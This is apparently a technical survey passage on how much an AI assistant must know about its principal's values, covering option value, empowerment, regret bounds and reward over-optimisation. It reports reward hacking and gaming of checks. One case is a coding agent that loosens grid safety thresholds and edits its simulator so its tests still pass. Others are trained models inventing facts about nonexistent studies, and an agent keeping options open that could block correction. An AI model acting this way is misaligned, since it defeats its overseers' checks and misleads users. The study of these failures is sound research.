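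| Waiting place | Request from the north | From the centre | From the south | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Centre | 7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

The driver should wait in the centre. If parking there costs 0.5 every ten minutes and is free in the north, the centre is still the better choice as long as the request comes within 40 minutes (ignoring discounting). But if 80 per cent of requests come from the north and the rest are evenly divided, the north is worth 8.8 and the centre 7.3, before subtracting parking costs. Keeping options open therefore still depends on which goals are likely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to specify.

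One existing method penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly generated goals. In a test on a small grid where a careless agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out, an agent with the penalty did better than one without it on 78 per cent of 1,000 random reward functions. In another grid, where the danger was bumping into a pedestrian, it did better on only 49 per cent.

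Unlike empowerment, which preserves what the person can achieve, delayed specification preserves what the assistant can achieve. This difference matters if the assistant might not hand over control. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent seeking to keep its own options open could prevent people from correcting it.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) applies similar reasoning to competition over the long-run future. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and AI systems with different goals control the other 1 per cent. A group of people with equal resources and equally capable AI assistants could use a strategy similar to whatever those systems use to gain influence. People should then keep about 99 per cent of the influence. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs show that a player can't be at a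 disadvantage because they could copy any winning strategy their opponent had.

The argument is about *flexible* influence, which people can decide how to use later. If the argument is right, an assistant can help its principal compete while knowing very little about her ultimate values, because the early steps are much the same whether she will eventually fund hospitals or collect paintings. The assistant can gather money, knowledge and computing power, keep her safe and in control, and give her time to work out what she wants.

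Christiano says this assumption could fail in several ways. For example, assistants that serve people may be harder to build than systems that don't. Copying also works less well when one side can destroy things that both need, because the side that cares less about the damage can make threats. And a person may refuse to copy a strategy that relies on lying, so the assistant has to know which methods she would reject.

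The assistant also has to compare resources with one another. Suppose it can get its principal either £100,000 or a seat on a hospital's board with the same effort. The seat may be worth more to her if she wants to improve hospitals, and almost nothing if she wants to collect paintings. Market prices help when she can easily trade one resource for another, but she can't buy back her health or a friend's trust at a known price. The assistant needs some rate of exchange between these things, and that rate depends on her values. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, has objected that this rate may be especially hard to find in novel situations.

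### When someone has to choose

Options are useful partly because people can eventually take one. If two restaurants cost the same and take up the same evening, a person can do the same things afterwards whichever they choose. Empowerment therefore gives the assistant no reason to prefer either, even if the person would love one and hate the other. Empowerment also sometimes favours the wrong choice. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple's decision to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday but which an assistant should not try to prevent.

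An assistant helping a woman prepare her will could value the house, gather the deeds and draft several versions without knowing how she wants to divide her estate. It could also make sure she can change the will later. But it can't use a count of her options to work out how much each child should get.

The same measures don't settle whose options should count. In Yang, Cakmak and colleagues' *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant helped one simulated person in a small grid while a bystander pursued a separate goal. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

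| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistant did far less harm when it ignored the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, weighted equally. In layouts where the original empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases, but the user earned significantly less reward. They note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

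Heitzig and Potham make this choice explicit. If person h has power I_h, their measure of the group's power is

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the person with the least power. Suppose an assistant can give Ana 6 bits and Ben 1.5, or give each of them 2. With ξ = 1, the unequal split scores 1.44 and the equal one 1.00. With ξ = 3, the scores are 4.5 and 5, so the assistant should choose the equal split. It could know everything about what Ana and Ben are able to do and still need someone to choose ξ.

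## Whether a larger set of options makes more values matter

An assistant gains options as it becomes more capable, and there is a simple argument that it then has to know more about its principal's values:

1. A more capable assistant can bring about outcomes that differ in features its old options left fixed.
2. Some of these outcomes would be best under values the principal might have.
3. More of her values are therefore decision-relevant.

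For example, an assistant that can only book restaurants needs to know what its principal thinks about food, noise and prices. Once it can also invest her savings, it needs to know how much risk she will accept and when she hopes to retire.

New abilities don't always lead to new kinds of outcome. An assistant that makes fewer mistakes when booking the same restaurants has improved, but its options still differ in the same features. However, abilities often turn out to have uses that nobody planned. *Flexibility, Profitability and Survival*, a paper on the economics of firms, gives the example of a company whose know-how from one product later helps it make others it could not have foreseen.

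When an assistant reaches a new kind of outcome, its past experience may not help. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that if every option scores the same on some feature, an assistant can't learn from a person's choices how much weight they give that feature. When options vary in more ways, the assistant can learn more from each choice.

The second premise can fail too. Suppose a new restaurant opens with worse food, more noise and higher prices than one already on the list. Nobody who likes good food, quiet and low prices would choose it, so the assistant has nothing more to learn about the principal's values. Bennouna and colleagues proved that the only differences that matter are between options that are best under some values the principal might have.

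Even when both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a new option can be so good that the assistant no longer needs to compare the old ones.

### New options can raise or lower the value of an answer

In the example of the Thai and Italian restaurants, the assistant assigned a probability of 0.6 that its principal liked spicy food, and learning whether she did was worth 1.8. The table shows how a third restaurant would change that value.

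| Third restaurant | Expected value without asking | Expected value after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Worth 10 whatever she likes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Worth 8 whatever she likes | 8 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Worth 12 if she dislikes spice, 0 otherwise | 7 | 10.8 | 3.8 |

If one restaurant is worth 10 to the user whether or not she likes spice, the assistant can book it without knowing her taste. Suppose a second restaurant is worth 12 if she dislikes spice and 0 if she likes it, with an expected value of 4.8. The assistant shouldn't book the second restaurant without asking, but having it as an option makes her answer more valuable, because if she dislikes spice, the assistant can book a restaurant worth 12 instead of 10.

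The effect of a new option can also depend on what the assistant already believes. Suppose it thinks the probability that she likes spice is 0.8. It will book Thai if it can't ask, and the answer is worth 1.0. Adding the restaurant worth 8 raises the value of the answer to 1.2, because if she dislikes spice, the assistant can book that restaurant, which is better than the Italian one. Adding the same restaurant lowered the value of the answer when the probability was 0.6.

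There is no general rule for whether a larger set of options makes more values matter. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, found that some properties of an information source consistently affect the value of information, while properties of the decision and the decision-maker have no consistent effect.

The effect is more predictable when flexibility means being able to change a decision after the information arrives. Merkhofer (1977), in *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility*, showed that information is never worth more than perfect information with full flexibility. Suppose the assistant has already booked the Italian restaurant. Learning whether she likes spice is worth 1.8 if it can switch freely, 1.2 if switching lowers the outcome's value by 1, and nothing if it can't switch. In all three cases the assistant would keep the Italian booking if it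 learned nothing, so more freedom to switch can't make the answer less valuable. Adding the restaurant worth 10 did make the answer less valuable, because it improved what the assistant could do without it.

Conversely, Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, linked the value of staying flexible to how much information a person expects to receive. Free cancellation is worth 1.8 if the assistant is certain to learn her taste before Friday, 0.9 if it has an even chance, and nothing if it won't learn it. Salanié and Treich, in *Option Value and Flexibility*, found that in more general models the prospect of future information can affect an earlier choice in either direction, and worked out when the direction is definite.

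Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, showed that adding one option makes all information at least as valuable as before, whatever the decision-maker believes at the start, if and only if the new option is *refining*. An option is refining if it is the best choice for some beliefs and a single old option was best for all of those beliefs.

Whitmeyer's example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first she can only put it in a cast or do nothing. Surgery is refining, because it is best only when she is confident that the bone is out of place, and it replaces just one of her earlier choices. Gentle exercises are not refining, because they are a reasonable compromise when she is unsure whether the hand is broken, and so they replace each of the earlier choices for some beliefs. If a sprain and a break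 are equally likely, a weak clue could have changed her treatment before, but now she will prescribe the exercises with or without it.

The restaurant worth 12 or 0 is like the surgery. It is best when the probability that she likes spice is below about 0.42, where the assistant would previously have booked Italian. The restaurant worth 8 is more like the exercises, because it replaces Italian completely and also replaces Thai when that probability is between 0.625 and 0.75.

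Whitmeyer also proved that repeating a decision makes information more valuable. One answer about spice that can guide ten dinners is worth 18. An assistant that acts on the same preference many times therefore has more reason to learn it, even if its options stay the same.

### Relevant directions can appear and disappear

A new option can also change how many directions in the space of weights are relevant. Suppose each option has scores on three features, and the assistant knows only that its principal gives each feature a positive weight.

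| Options | Relevant directions |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 2) | 0 |

With the first two options, the assistant only needs to know whether w₁ or w₂ is larger. If it can also choose (0, 0, 1), it has to compare w₃ with them too, which fits the argument from larger option sets. But if the added option is (2, 2, 2) instead, it doesn't need to know any of the weights, because that option is worth 2w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃, which is always more than w₁ or w₂ alone.

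An option can have several of these effects as it improves. Suppose the assistant can choose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) or an all-round option that scores c on every feature. If c is 0.3, the all-round option is never best, and two directions are relevant. If c is 0.6, it is best unless the person puts more than 60 per cent of their total weight on one feature. The assistant has to find out whether they do, which makes a third direction relevant. Once c reaches 1, the all-round option is always best and no direction is relevant.

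Even a very capable assistant would probably still need to know something about its principal's values, because an assistant that can achieve (2, 2, 2) can probably do other new things too. If it can divide six units of effort among the features as it likes, it can also achieve (6, 0, 0), which is better than (2, 2, 2) for anyone who gives the first feature more than a third of the total weight. Two directions are then relevant again. A single option can be best for everyone only if the assistant cannot improve one feature by giving up some of another. In the case of the will, an assistant that doubled the value of the estate could leave every child better off, but it would still have to know how to divide the money.

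### Why the number of options may not matter

The number of relevant directions cannot exceed the number of features. If restaurants differ only in food, quiet and price, there are at most three relevant directions, whether the assistant chooses among three restaurants or a million.

More options could still require the assistant to know each weight more precisely, but only up to a point if it may accept a small regret. Suppose each weight in the assistant's estimate ŵ is within e of the true weight in w, and the absolute values of each option's scores add up to at most B. Then the assistant's estimate of any option's value is wrong by at most Be.

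Let a be the option with the highest estimated value and a* the one that is truly best. Then

w · f(a*) ≤ ŵ · f(a*) + Be ≤ ŵ · f(a) + Be ≤ w · f(a) + 2Be

The outer steps each allow for an error of Be in one option's estimated value. The middle step holds because the assistant chose a, so the estimated value of a is at least as high as that of a*. The regret is therefore at most 2Be, however many options there are.

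For the three restaurants A, B and C, the highest total score is 20. If the assistant knows each weight to within 0.01, its regret is at most 2 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.4. Ana's best restaurant is worth 0.6 more to her than the next best, so the assistant will choose it.

The same calculation shows how much information is enough. If every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the principal will accept a regret of r, the assistant can divide the range of each weight into B/r equal parts and find out which part contains the true weight. With d features, this takes about

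d log₂(B/r) bits

With three features, a maximum total score of 20 and an acceptable regret of 0.1, an assistant would need at most about 23 bits of information about a person's values, whether it had a million options or 10⁴⁰⁰. Arumugam and Van Roy's limit, log₂ N bits for N options, is about 20 bits for a million options and 1,329 bits for 10⁴⁰⁰.

### Learning from a lifetime of choices

An assistant that learns from its principal's choices, instead of measuring her weights directly, can also limit its mistakes however many options there are. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the assistant proposes a plan for each task in a long series. If the plan falls short of the best one by more than ε, the principal shows the assistant what she would have done.

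The assistant encloses all the weights that fit the evidence in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and acts on the weights at its centre. Each mistake allows it to discard half of the ellipsoid and draw a smaller one around the rest. Weights very close to the true ones always remain inside, so the ellipsoid can't keep shrinking for ever. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and no option's scores add up to more than 1, ignoring minus signs, the number of mistakes is at most

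2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

With three features and ε = 0.1, this comes to 101 mistakes over any number of tasks. The paper also proves that on some series of tasks, any assistant makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

More recent research studies the total regret when the assistant recommends something from a new list each round and then sees the principal's best choice. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives an efficient method whose total regret grows as d ln T over T rounds, with an extra term if the principal sometimes chooses badly. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, found a limit on total regret that does not grow with the number of rounds.

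Dewasurendra's method starts with many candidate descriptions of how far each option falls short of the best. It includes candidates at every level of accuracy and lets them vote:

1. Each candidate votes for every option it rates as close enough to the best, and the assistant recommends the option with the most weighted votes.
2. When the principal makes her choice, the assistant discards every candidate that did not vote for it.
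3. If a candidate voted for the principal's choice but not for the assistant's, its weight doubles.

The total weight never increases. At each level of accuracy, at least one candidate is close enough to the truth to remain after every round, and its weight doubles whenever the assistant makes an error larger than that level. Because the candidate's weight can't exceed the total, the number of such errors is limited. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, the total regret is at most d(log₂ 3 + 3) + 3 times an upper limit on the loss from one choice. This factor is about 17 for three features and 460 for a hundred.

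Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reduced the growth of total regret from d to √d for weights and scores of limited size, and no method can achieve slower growth. But the constant in front of √d is about two million, so the result isn't yet a useful guarantee for ordinary numbers of features. The running time of Sakaue's method can also grow exponentially with d. According to Sakaue, a method by Cai and colleagues keeps total regret proportional to d and needs only one optimisation and about d² arithmetic operations per round.

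These results assume that the person can identify the best option, or at least a very good one, after the assistant has acted. This is reasonable for a short list of restaurants, but much less so for a million investment plans, where the person may need help because they can't find the best one themselves.

### Ranking a long list

People often find it easier to compare two options than to pick the best from a long list. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how many comparisons an assistant needs to rank n options completely. They assume each option has a known position in a space of d features, and the person prefers options closer to some ideal point. Rewards that are weighted sums of features are a special case.

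Without this assumption, any of the n! possible orders of n options could be the right one, and standard sorting methods take about n log₂ n comparisons. The assumption reduces the number of possible orders, which then grows only as n²ᵈ, where d is the number of features. For 1,000 options and three features, there are roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ possible orders, so an assistant needs at least about 54 yes-or-no answers, while standard sorting would take about 10,000.

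Jamieson and Nowak's method adds the options one at a time, in random order, and compares each new option with the earlier ones. It asks the person about a pair only if their previous answers don't already determine which option is better. As the list grows, the possible positions of the ideal point shrink to a small region, so most comparisons need no question. The average number of questions is proportional to d log n, so doubling the number of options raises it by a fixed amount.

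An optician can similarly find a good prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" about a handful of well-chosen lenses. If the assistant picked pairs at random, it would have to ask about nearly all the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 options. Even with well-chosen questions, some unusual arrangements of n options require at least n − 1 comparisons. If people sometimes answer wrongly, a version of the method can still find a ranking that is probably close to correct, using a number of questions proportional to d log² n.

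### Three ways the need can still grow

The limits on what an assistant has to know depend on the number of features, the size of their scores and how much regret its principal will accept. The assistant may therefore still need to know more when there are new features, when outcomes are more extreme, or when options are nearly tied and only the very best will do.

Each additional feature requires another log₂(B/r) bits, and some regret that grows with the number of features is unavoidable. Dewasurendra describes a series of d decisions that each depend on a different weight, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The assistant gets no evidence about a weight until after it makes the corresponding decision, so it is wrong half the time. If each mistake adds 1 to the regret, any method has an expected total regret of at least d/2.

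An assistant may also not know which features to ask about. Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, distinguish "Small World" uncertainty, which concerns questions a decision-maker has already defined, from "Large World" uncertainty, which includes options and preferences they haven't yet put into words. Someone betting on coin flips could ask a clairvoyant how the next coin will land, but a clairvoyant who answers only the questions asked will never suggest betting on horses instead. The value-of-information calculations and the limits on regret all concern Small World uncertainty. Chávez and Shachter think planning for every Large World possibility is infeasible, so they instead look for clues in how a plan performs when known uncertainties change.

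**More extreme outcomes.** If the scores can be a thousand times larger, the same error in the weights can cause a thousand times more regret. To keep the regret as low as before, the assistant needs to know each weight a thousand times more precisely. This takes only about ten more bits per feature, but people may not be able to supply them. If each answer about a weight contains an independent random error, for example, the assistant needs four times as many answers to halve the error in their average. A thousandfold improvement would then take a million times as many answers. (If every score grows by the same factor, the best option stays the same, so the extra precision matters only if the principal judges losses on a fixed scale.)

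Longer plans have a similar effect. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that if the estimated reward at each step is wrong by at most δ, the estimated value of any policy is wrong by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

With δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9, but it can reach 10 when γ is 0.999. The assistant's regret can be up to twice this error. An assistant that knows a person's values well enough to help over a few hours can therefore still choose badly when planning for decades.

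The office-supplies robot could make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, so it only had to know which of three ranges contained θ, the person's relative liking for paperclips. Suppose a better machine lets it make any amounts p and q with p² + q² = 90². Every value of θ now has a different best mixture, and the robot has to know θ exactly to find it. But mixtures close to the best one are almost as good, so a small error in θ causes little regret. If θ is 0.8 and the robot estimates it at 0.75, it makes about 85 paperclips and 28 staples, and its regret is only 0.2, when the best mixture is worth 74.2.

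The new machine also makes information about θ less valuable. With the original three options, when the robot thought that 0.2 and 0.8 were equally likely, learning θ was worth 72 − 50 = 22. With the new machine, the robot can make about 64 of each without asking, so learning θ is worth only 74.2 − 63.6 = 10.6. With infinitely many options, the robot needs far more information to make the best choice, but it loses less without that information.

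The guarantees on lifetime regret allow for near-ties in the same way. Sakaue limits the total regret, but an assistant could stay within that limit and still make slightly suboptimal recommendations for as long as it operates.

### What greater capability is likely to change

A superhuman assistant would probably face all three kinds of growth. Near-ties are almost certain, because an assistant that can make many plans can also make many slight variations of each, but these near-ties should rarely matter much. More extreme outcomes are likely if people trust such assistants with larger sums of money and longer projects. The assistant would then need more precise knowledge of values it already knew about.

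New features are harder to prepare for, and technology has often introduced them. A pregnant woman didn't have to weigh the risk of miscarriage against learning about a chromosomal abnormality until there were prenatal tests that carried that risk. Chajewska and colleagues designed their program to help with this choice. Life support likewise made it necessary to ask whether someone would want to be kept alive with little chance of waking. Technology has also made some preferences less important. When international phone calls were expensive, people had to decide how much a conversation with a relative abroad was worth, but few have to now.

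A new technology doesn't necessarily make more of a person's values relevant. A new medicine, for instance, might affect only how long she lives, how much pain she feels and how much money she has left. An assistant that already knows how she weighs these could advise her about the medicine without learning more about her values. A machine that could copy her mind would be a harder case, because the assistant couldn't tell from her views on health and money whether she would regard the copy as herself.

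The argument from larger option sets is therefore strongest when new outcomes can't be described in terms of features the assistant already understands. The mathematical results don't show how often this happens, because they take the list of features as given. The historical examples show that it sometimes happens, but no one seems to have directly measured how many more of a person's values become relevant as an assistant grows more capable. Measuring this would also be difficult, since the hardness result of Ye and colleagues applies even when the full list of features is known.

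## What it costs to leave out a value that matters

The results so far mostly assume that the assistant's list of features is complete. An assistant whose reward function leaves out a feature its principal cares about may still help her at first, because gains on the included features can outweigh small losses on the missing one. If it keeps optimising, the losses can grow until she would have been better off without it.

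### Ten free hours

Suppose Ana has ten free hours a week, which her assistant divides between piano practice (x hours) and seeing friends (y hours). The value of the week to her is

ln x + ln y, with x + y = 10

The logarithms mean that each extra hour of an activity adds less than the one before. Ana asks for more practice and doesn't mention her friends, so the assistant maximises ln x alone.

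| Practice | Friends | Assistant's reward | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

Extra practice adds value at a rate of 1/x per hour, and losing time with friends removes it at a rate of 1/y. At the start these rates are 1/2 and 1/8, so the change helps her. The rates are equal at five hours each, and any further shift toward practice removes more value than it adds. With more than eight hours of practice, Ana is worse off than when she started. The last step in the table raises the assistant's reward by 0.1 and leaves her 2.2 worse off. As her time with friends approaches zero, her loss grows without limit.

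### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens in general. Their principal wants more of each of L features, but her reward function includes only J of them. The features draw on shared resources, such as time or money, so the assistant eventually has to lower one to raise another. It changes the world gradually until its reward is as high as possible.

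If the assistant settles on a final state, every feature left out of its reward is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the assistant could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise a feature that earns reward.

The lowest level may be tolerable. If Ana's friends visit for an hour each week whatever the assistant does, the value of her week can't fall below 2.20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimisation takes the principal below any level of value one cares to name if two conditions hold:

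- For every level of value, the states that are both possible and worth at least that much to her form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for her.
- At least one unmentioned feature can fall far enough.

The result holds whichever J features the reward function mentions and whatever route the assistant takes. If the first condition fails, an assistant can maximise at least one incomplete reward function without this guaranteed harm. For example, if Ana valued her week at x + y, every split would be worth 10, and she would lose nothing by leaving her friends out of the reward function.

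Diminishing returns are a common reason the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the value gained by spending slightly more of the shared resource on it. Ana's sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as that feature grows.

The main example in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is a website that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores can't go below zero and start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement could pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, but it would end near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1.

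A real assistant may have picked up some of its principal's values in other ways. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this by giving each unmeasured feature a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight, where λ measures how strongly the measured reward drives behaviour. They proved that the result is still worse than the ideal. The size of the loss depends on λ. If the assistant gives Ana's friends half their true weight, it schedules 6.7 hours of practice and her week is worth 3.10, better than where she started. If it gives them a tenth, it schedules 9.1 hours and her week is worth 2.11.

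Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) without a list of features. They consider an agent that maximises a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

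Marklund and colleagues proved that a safe reward function must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's true preferences. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If D is 2.3 bits and p is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits. The restaurant assistant, which knew all three features, needed only about 23 bits. The numbers differ so much because Marklund and colleagues assume that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, whereas in a weighted sum every choice is evidence about the same few weights. They argue that letting the agent generalise between similar outcomes would not help much, but they tested only a simple form of generalisation.

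They also proved that, even with little information about the true preferences, there is a reward function that does better than uninformed behaviour if the designer limits how strongly the agent optimises it. As in Ana's case, optimisation helps up to a point and then does harm.

### Forgotten features look like irrelevant ones

The dinner assistant can safely ignore its principal's political views until restaurant B starts donating to a campaign. Its reward function has no term for political causes, so it gives the restaurants the same scores before and after the donations begin, and it can't tell from its calculations whether ignoring those views is still safe.

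An assistant that knows about a feature but not its weight is much better off than one whose model leaves the feature out, because it can work out that different weights would lead to different choices, and ask. The second assistant calculates that a question about the feature is worth nothing, because every set of values it considers possible gives the same ranking.

A good record doesn't show that an assistant has learned every value it needs, either. The assistant's bookings were right before the restaurant began donating, but they would have been right whether or not its principal cared about politics. A designer may also leave out a feature that doesn't matter at the time but does once the assistant gains new options.

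*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't include this effect. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) argues that designers can't identify all such effects in advance, because people use the same system in many different settings. Evidence of these effects then has to come from outside the model, such as from the rug's owner. Even a complaint may not be enough. If Ana objects to her new schedule, an assistant that has no term for friends might conclude that she no longer likes the piano.

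### How far training can push a language model

Developers often train language models on scores from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They may also have a language model grade each answer against a written list of criteria, called a *rubric*. Both scores only approximate quality and can leave out parts of it. In *reward over-optimisation*, further training raises the score while true quality falls.

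Researchers measure the effect of leaving out a value by having a second, usually stronger, judge that plays no part in training grade the same answers. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the second judge's scores first rose with the square root of the model's divergence from its starting behaviour, then declined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin before a model has gone through its training data once.

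In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and fell to about 28 per cent by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Sonnet's grades can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

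Such a decline could mean that the training judge misapplies the rubric or that the rubric omits something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong judge and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. On an independent medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement.

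With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, and the score on the medical test kept rising. But when Mahmoud and colleagues asked judges to compare whole answers without the rubric, the judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant, and a better judge could not correct for qualities the rubric left out.

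Leaving out a value doesn't always make quality collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and penalised them for moving far from their starting behaviour. By the end, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality, as measured by two larger reward models, but quality mostly levelled off. Neither reward model used in training could check facts, and this omission led to opposite kinds of bad answer. One rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented information about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100 per cent of tests. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and models trained on it left 67 to 98 per cent of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

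In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the divergence was sharper. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion-parameter model's rating from its training judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from an independent judge fell from 803 to 502. (The two scales are not comparable.)

The number of training steps before quality peaks depends on the model and the settings, so it is a poor general measure of how far training can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, instead relate the possible gain to the amount of preference data. Suppose people make M comparisons between pairs of answers, and training may move the model by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most K. In their model, the gain in true quality, measured in standard deviations, is at most

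√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that any given answer is suitable for a particular prompt. If p is 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8 to 5.2. It also raises the divergence beyond which further optimisation can't improve the bound from 7.1 to 13.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with this range of data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned to predict them. The researchers then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak in true quality closely followed the predicted square root of log M, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest models. The researchers did not test the formula with human preferences or by training a language model on the rewards.

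### Updating the reward during the task

If an incomplete reward function helps at first, the principal can replace it before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works if the principal always includes the features with the highest sensitivities. Ana should ask for more practice when she has two hours of it, and for more time with friends if she ever has eight hours of practice. When she has five hours of each, she should tell the assistant to stop.

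The assistant must also change the schedule slowly relative to how often she checks it. If it reallocates four hours between checks, it can turn a schedule of four and six hours into one of eight and two, lowering the value from 3.18 to 2.77. The proof also assumes that the assistant never wastes resources and never stops her from changing its instructions.

Even then, the guarantee can stop holding before the principal reaches the best outcome. Suppose Ana practises for two hours, sees friends for two and reads for six, and can mention only one activity at a time. Practice and friends now have equal sensitivities. If she asks for more practice, the assistant may take the time from her friends rather than from reading, which makes her worse off.

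For language models, developers can collect new feedback and retrain the reward model. Wang and colleagues cite Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, who found that this reduces over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, which the language model exploited until training collapsed. The paper proposes adjusting the reward model continually as the language model changes.

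Wang and colleagues tested random audits. For some answers, they replaced the learned reward with the score for true quality and subtracted a fine if the learned reward had been much too high. They kept the average fine constant and compared frequent small fines with rare large ones. The table shows how often judges preferred the trained model to the model before training.

| Answers audited | Size of fine | Judges preferred the trained model |
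|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Audits require a measure of true quality, so they can't catch something that the auditor also leaves out. Yang and colleagues' method has the same limitation because it doesn't add missing criteria to the rubric. At each training step, they ignored a random selection of the rubric's criteria so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. Ignoring about half raised the average score on science questions late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

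### Keeping other features where they are

An assistant could instead improve the features it knows about while holding everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that any increase in its reward is then a real gain for the person it is helping, provided that it values those features correctly.

Forbidding the assistant to reduce other activities can rule out most of the useful things it could do. Ana's ten hours are already full, so an assistant that has to preserve her eight hours with friends can't add any practice. If it may cut her time with friends by one hour, it can raise the value of her week from 2.77 to 3.04, but the best schedule is worth 3.22.

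Combining this rule with regular updates works better. In the example with reading, Ana first mentions practice and reading, and the assistant keeps her time with friends fixed while moving two hours from reading to practice. This raises the value from 3.18 to 3.47. She then mentions friends and reading, and the value rises to 3.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the principal repeatedly mentions the features with the highest and lowest sensitivities, this process approaches the best outcome, which here is three hours and twenty minutes for each activity.

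The assistant still has to know what to hold constant. A designer can penalise every change to the world, but the assistant may then avoid harmless changes too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard when the set of features is large and unknown.

### Preparing for the worst case

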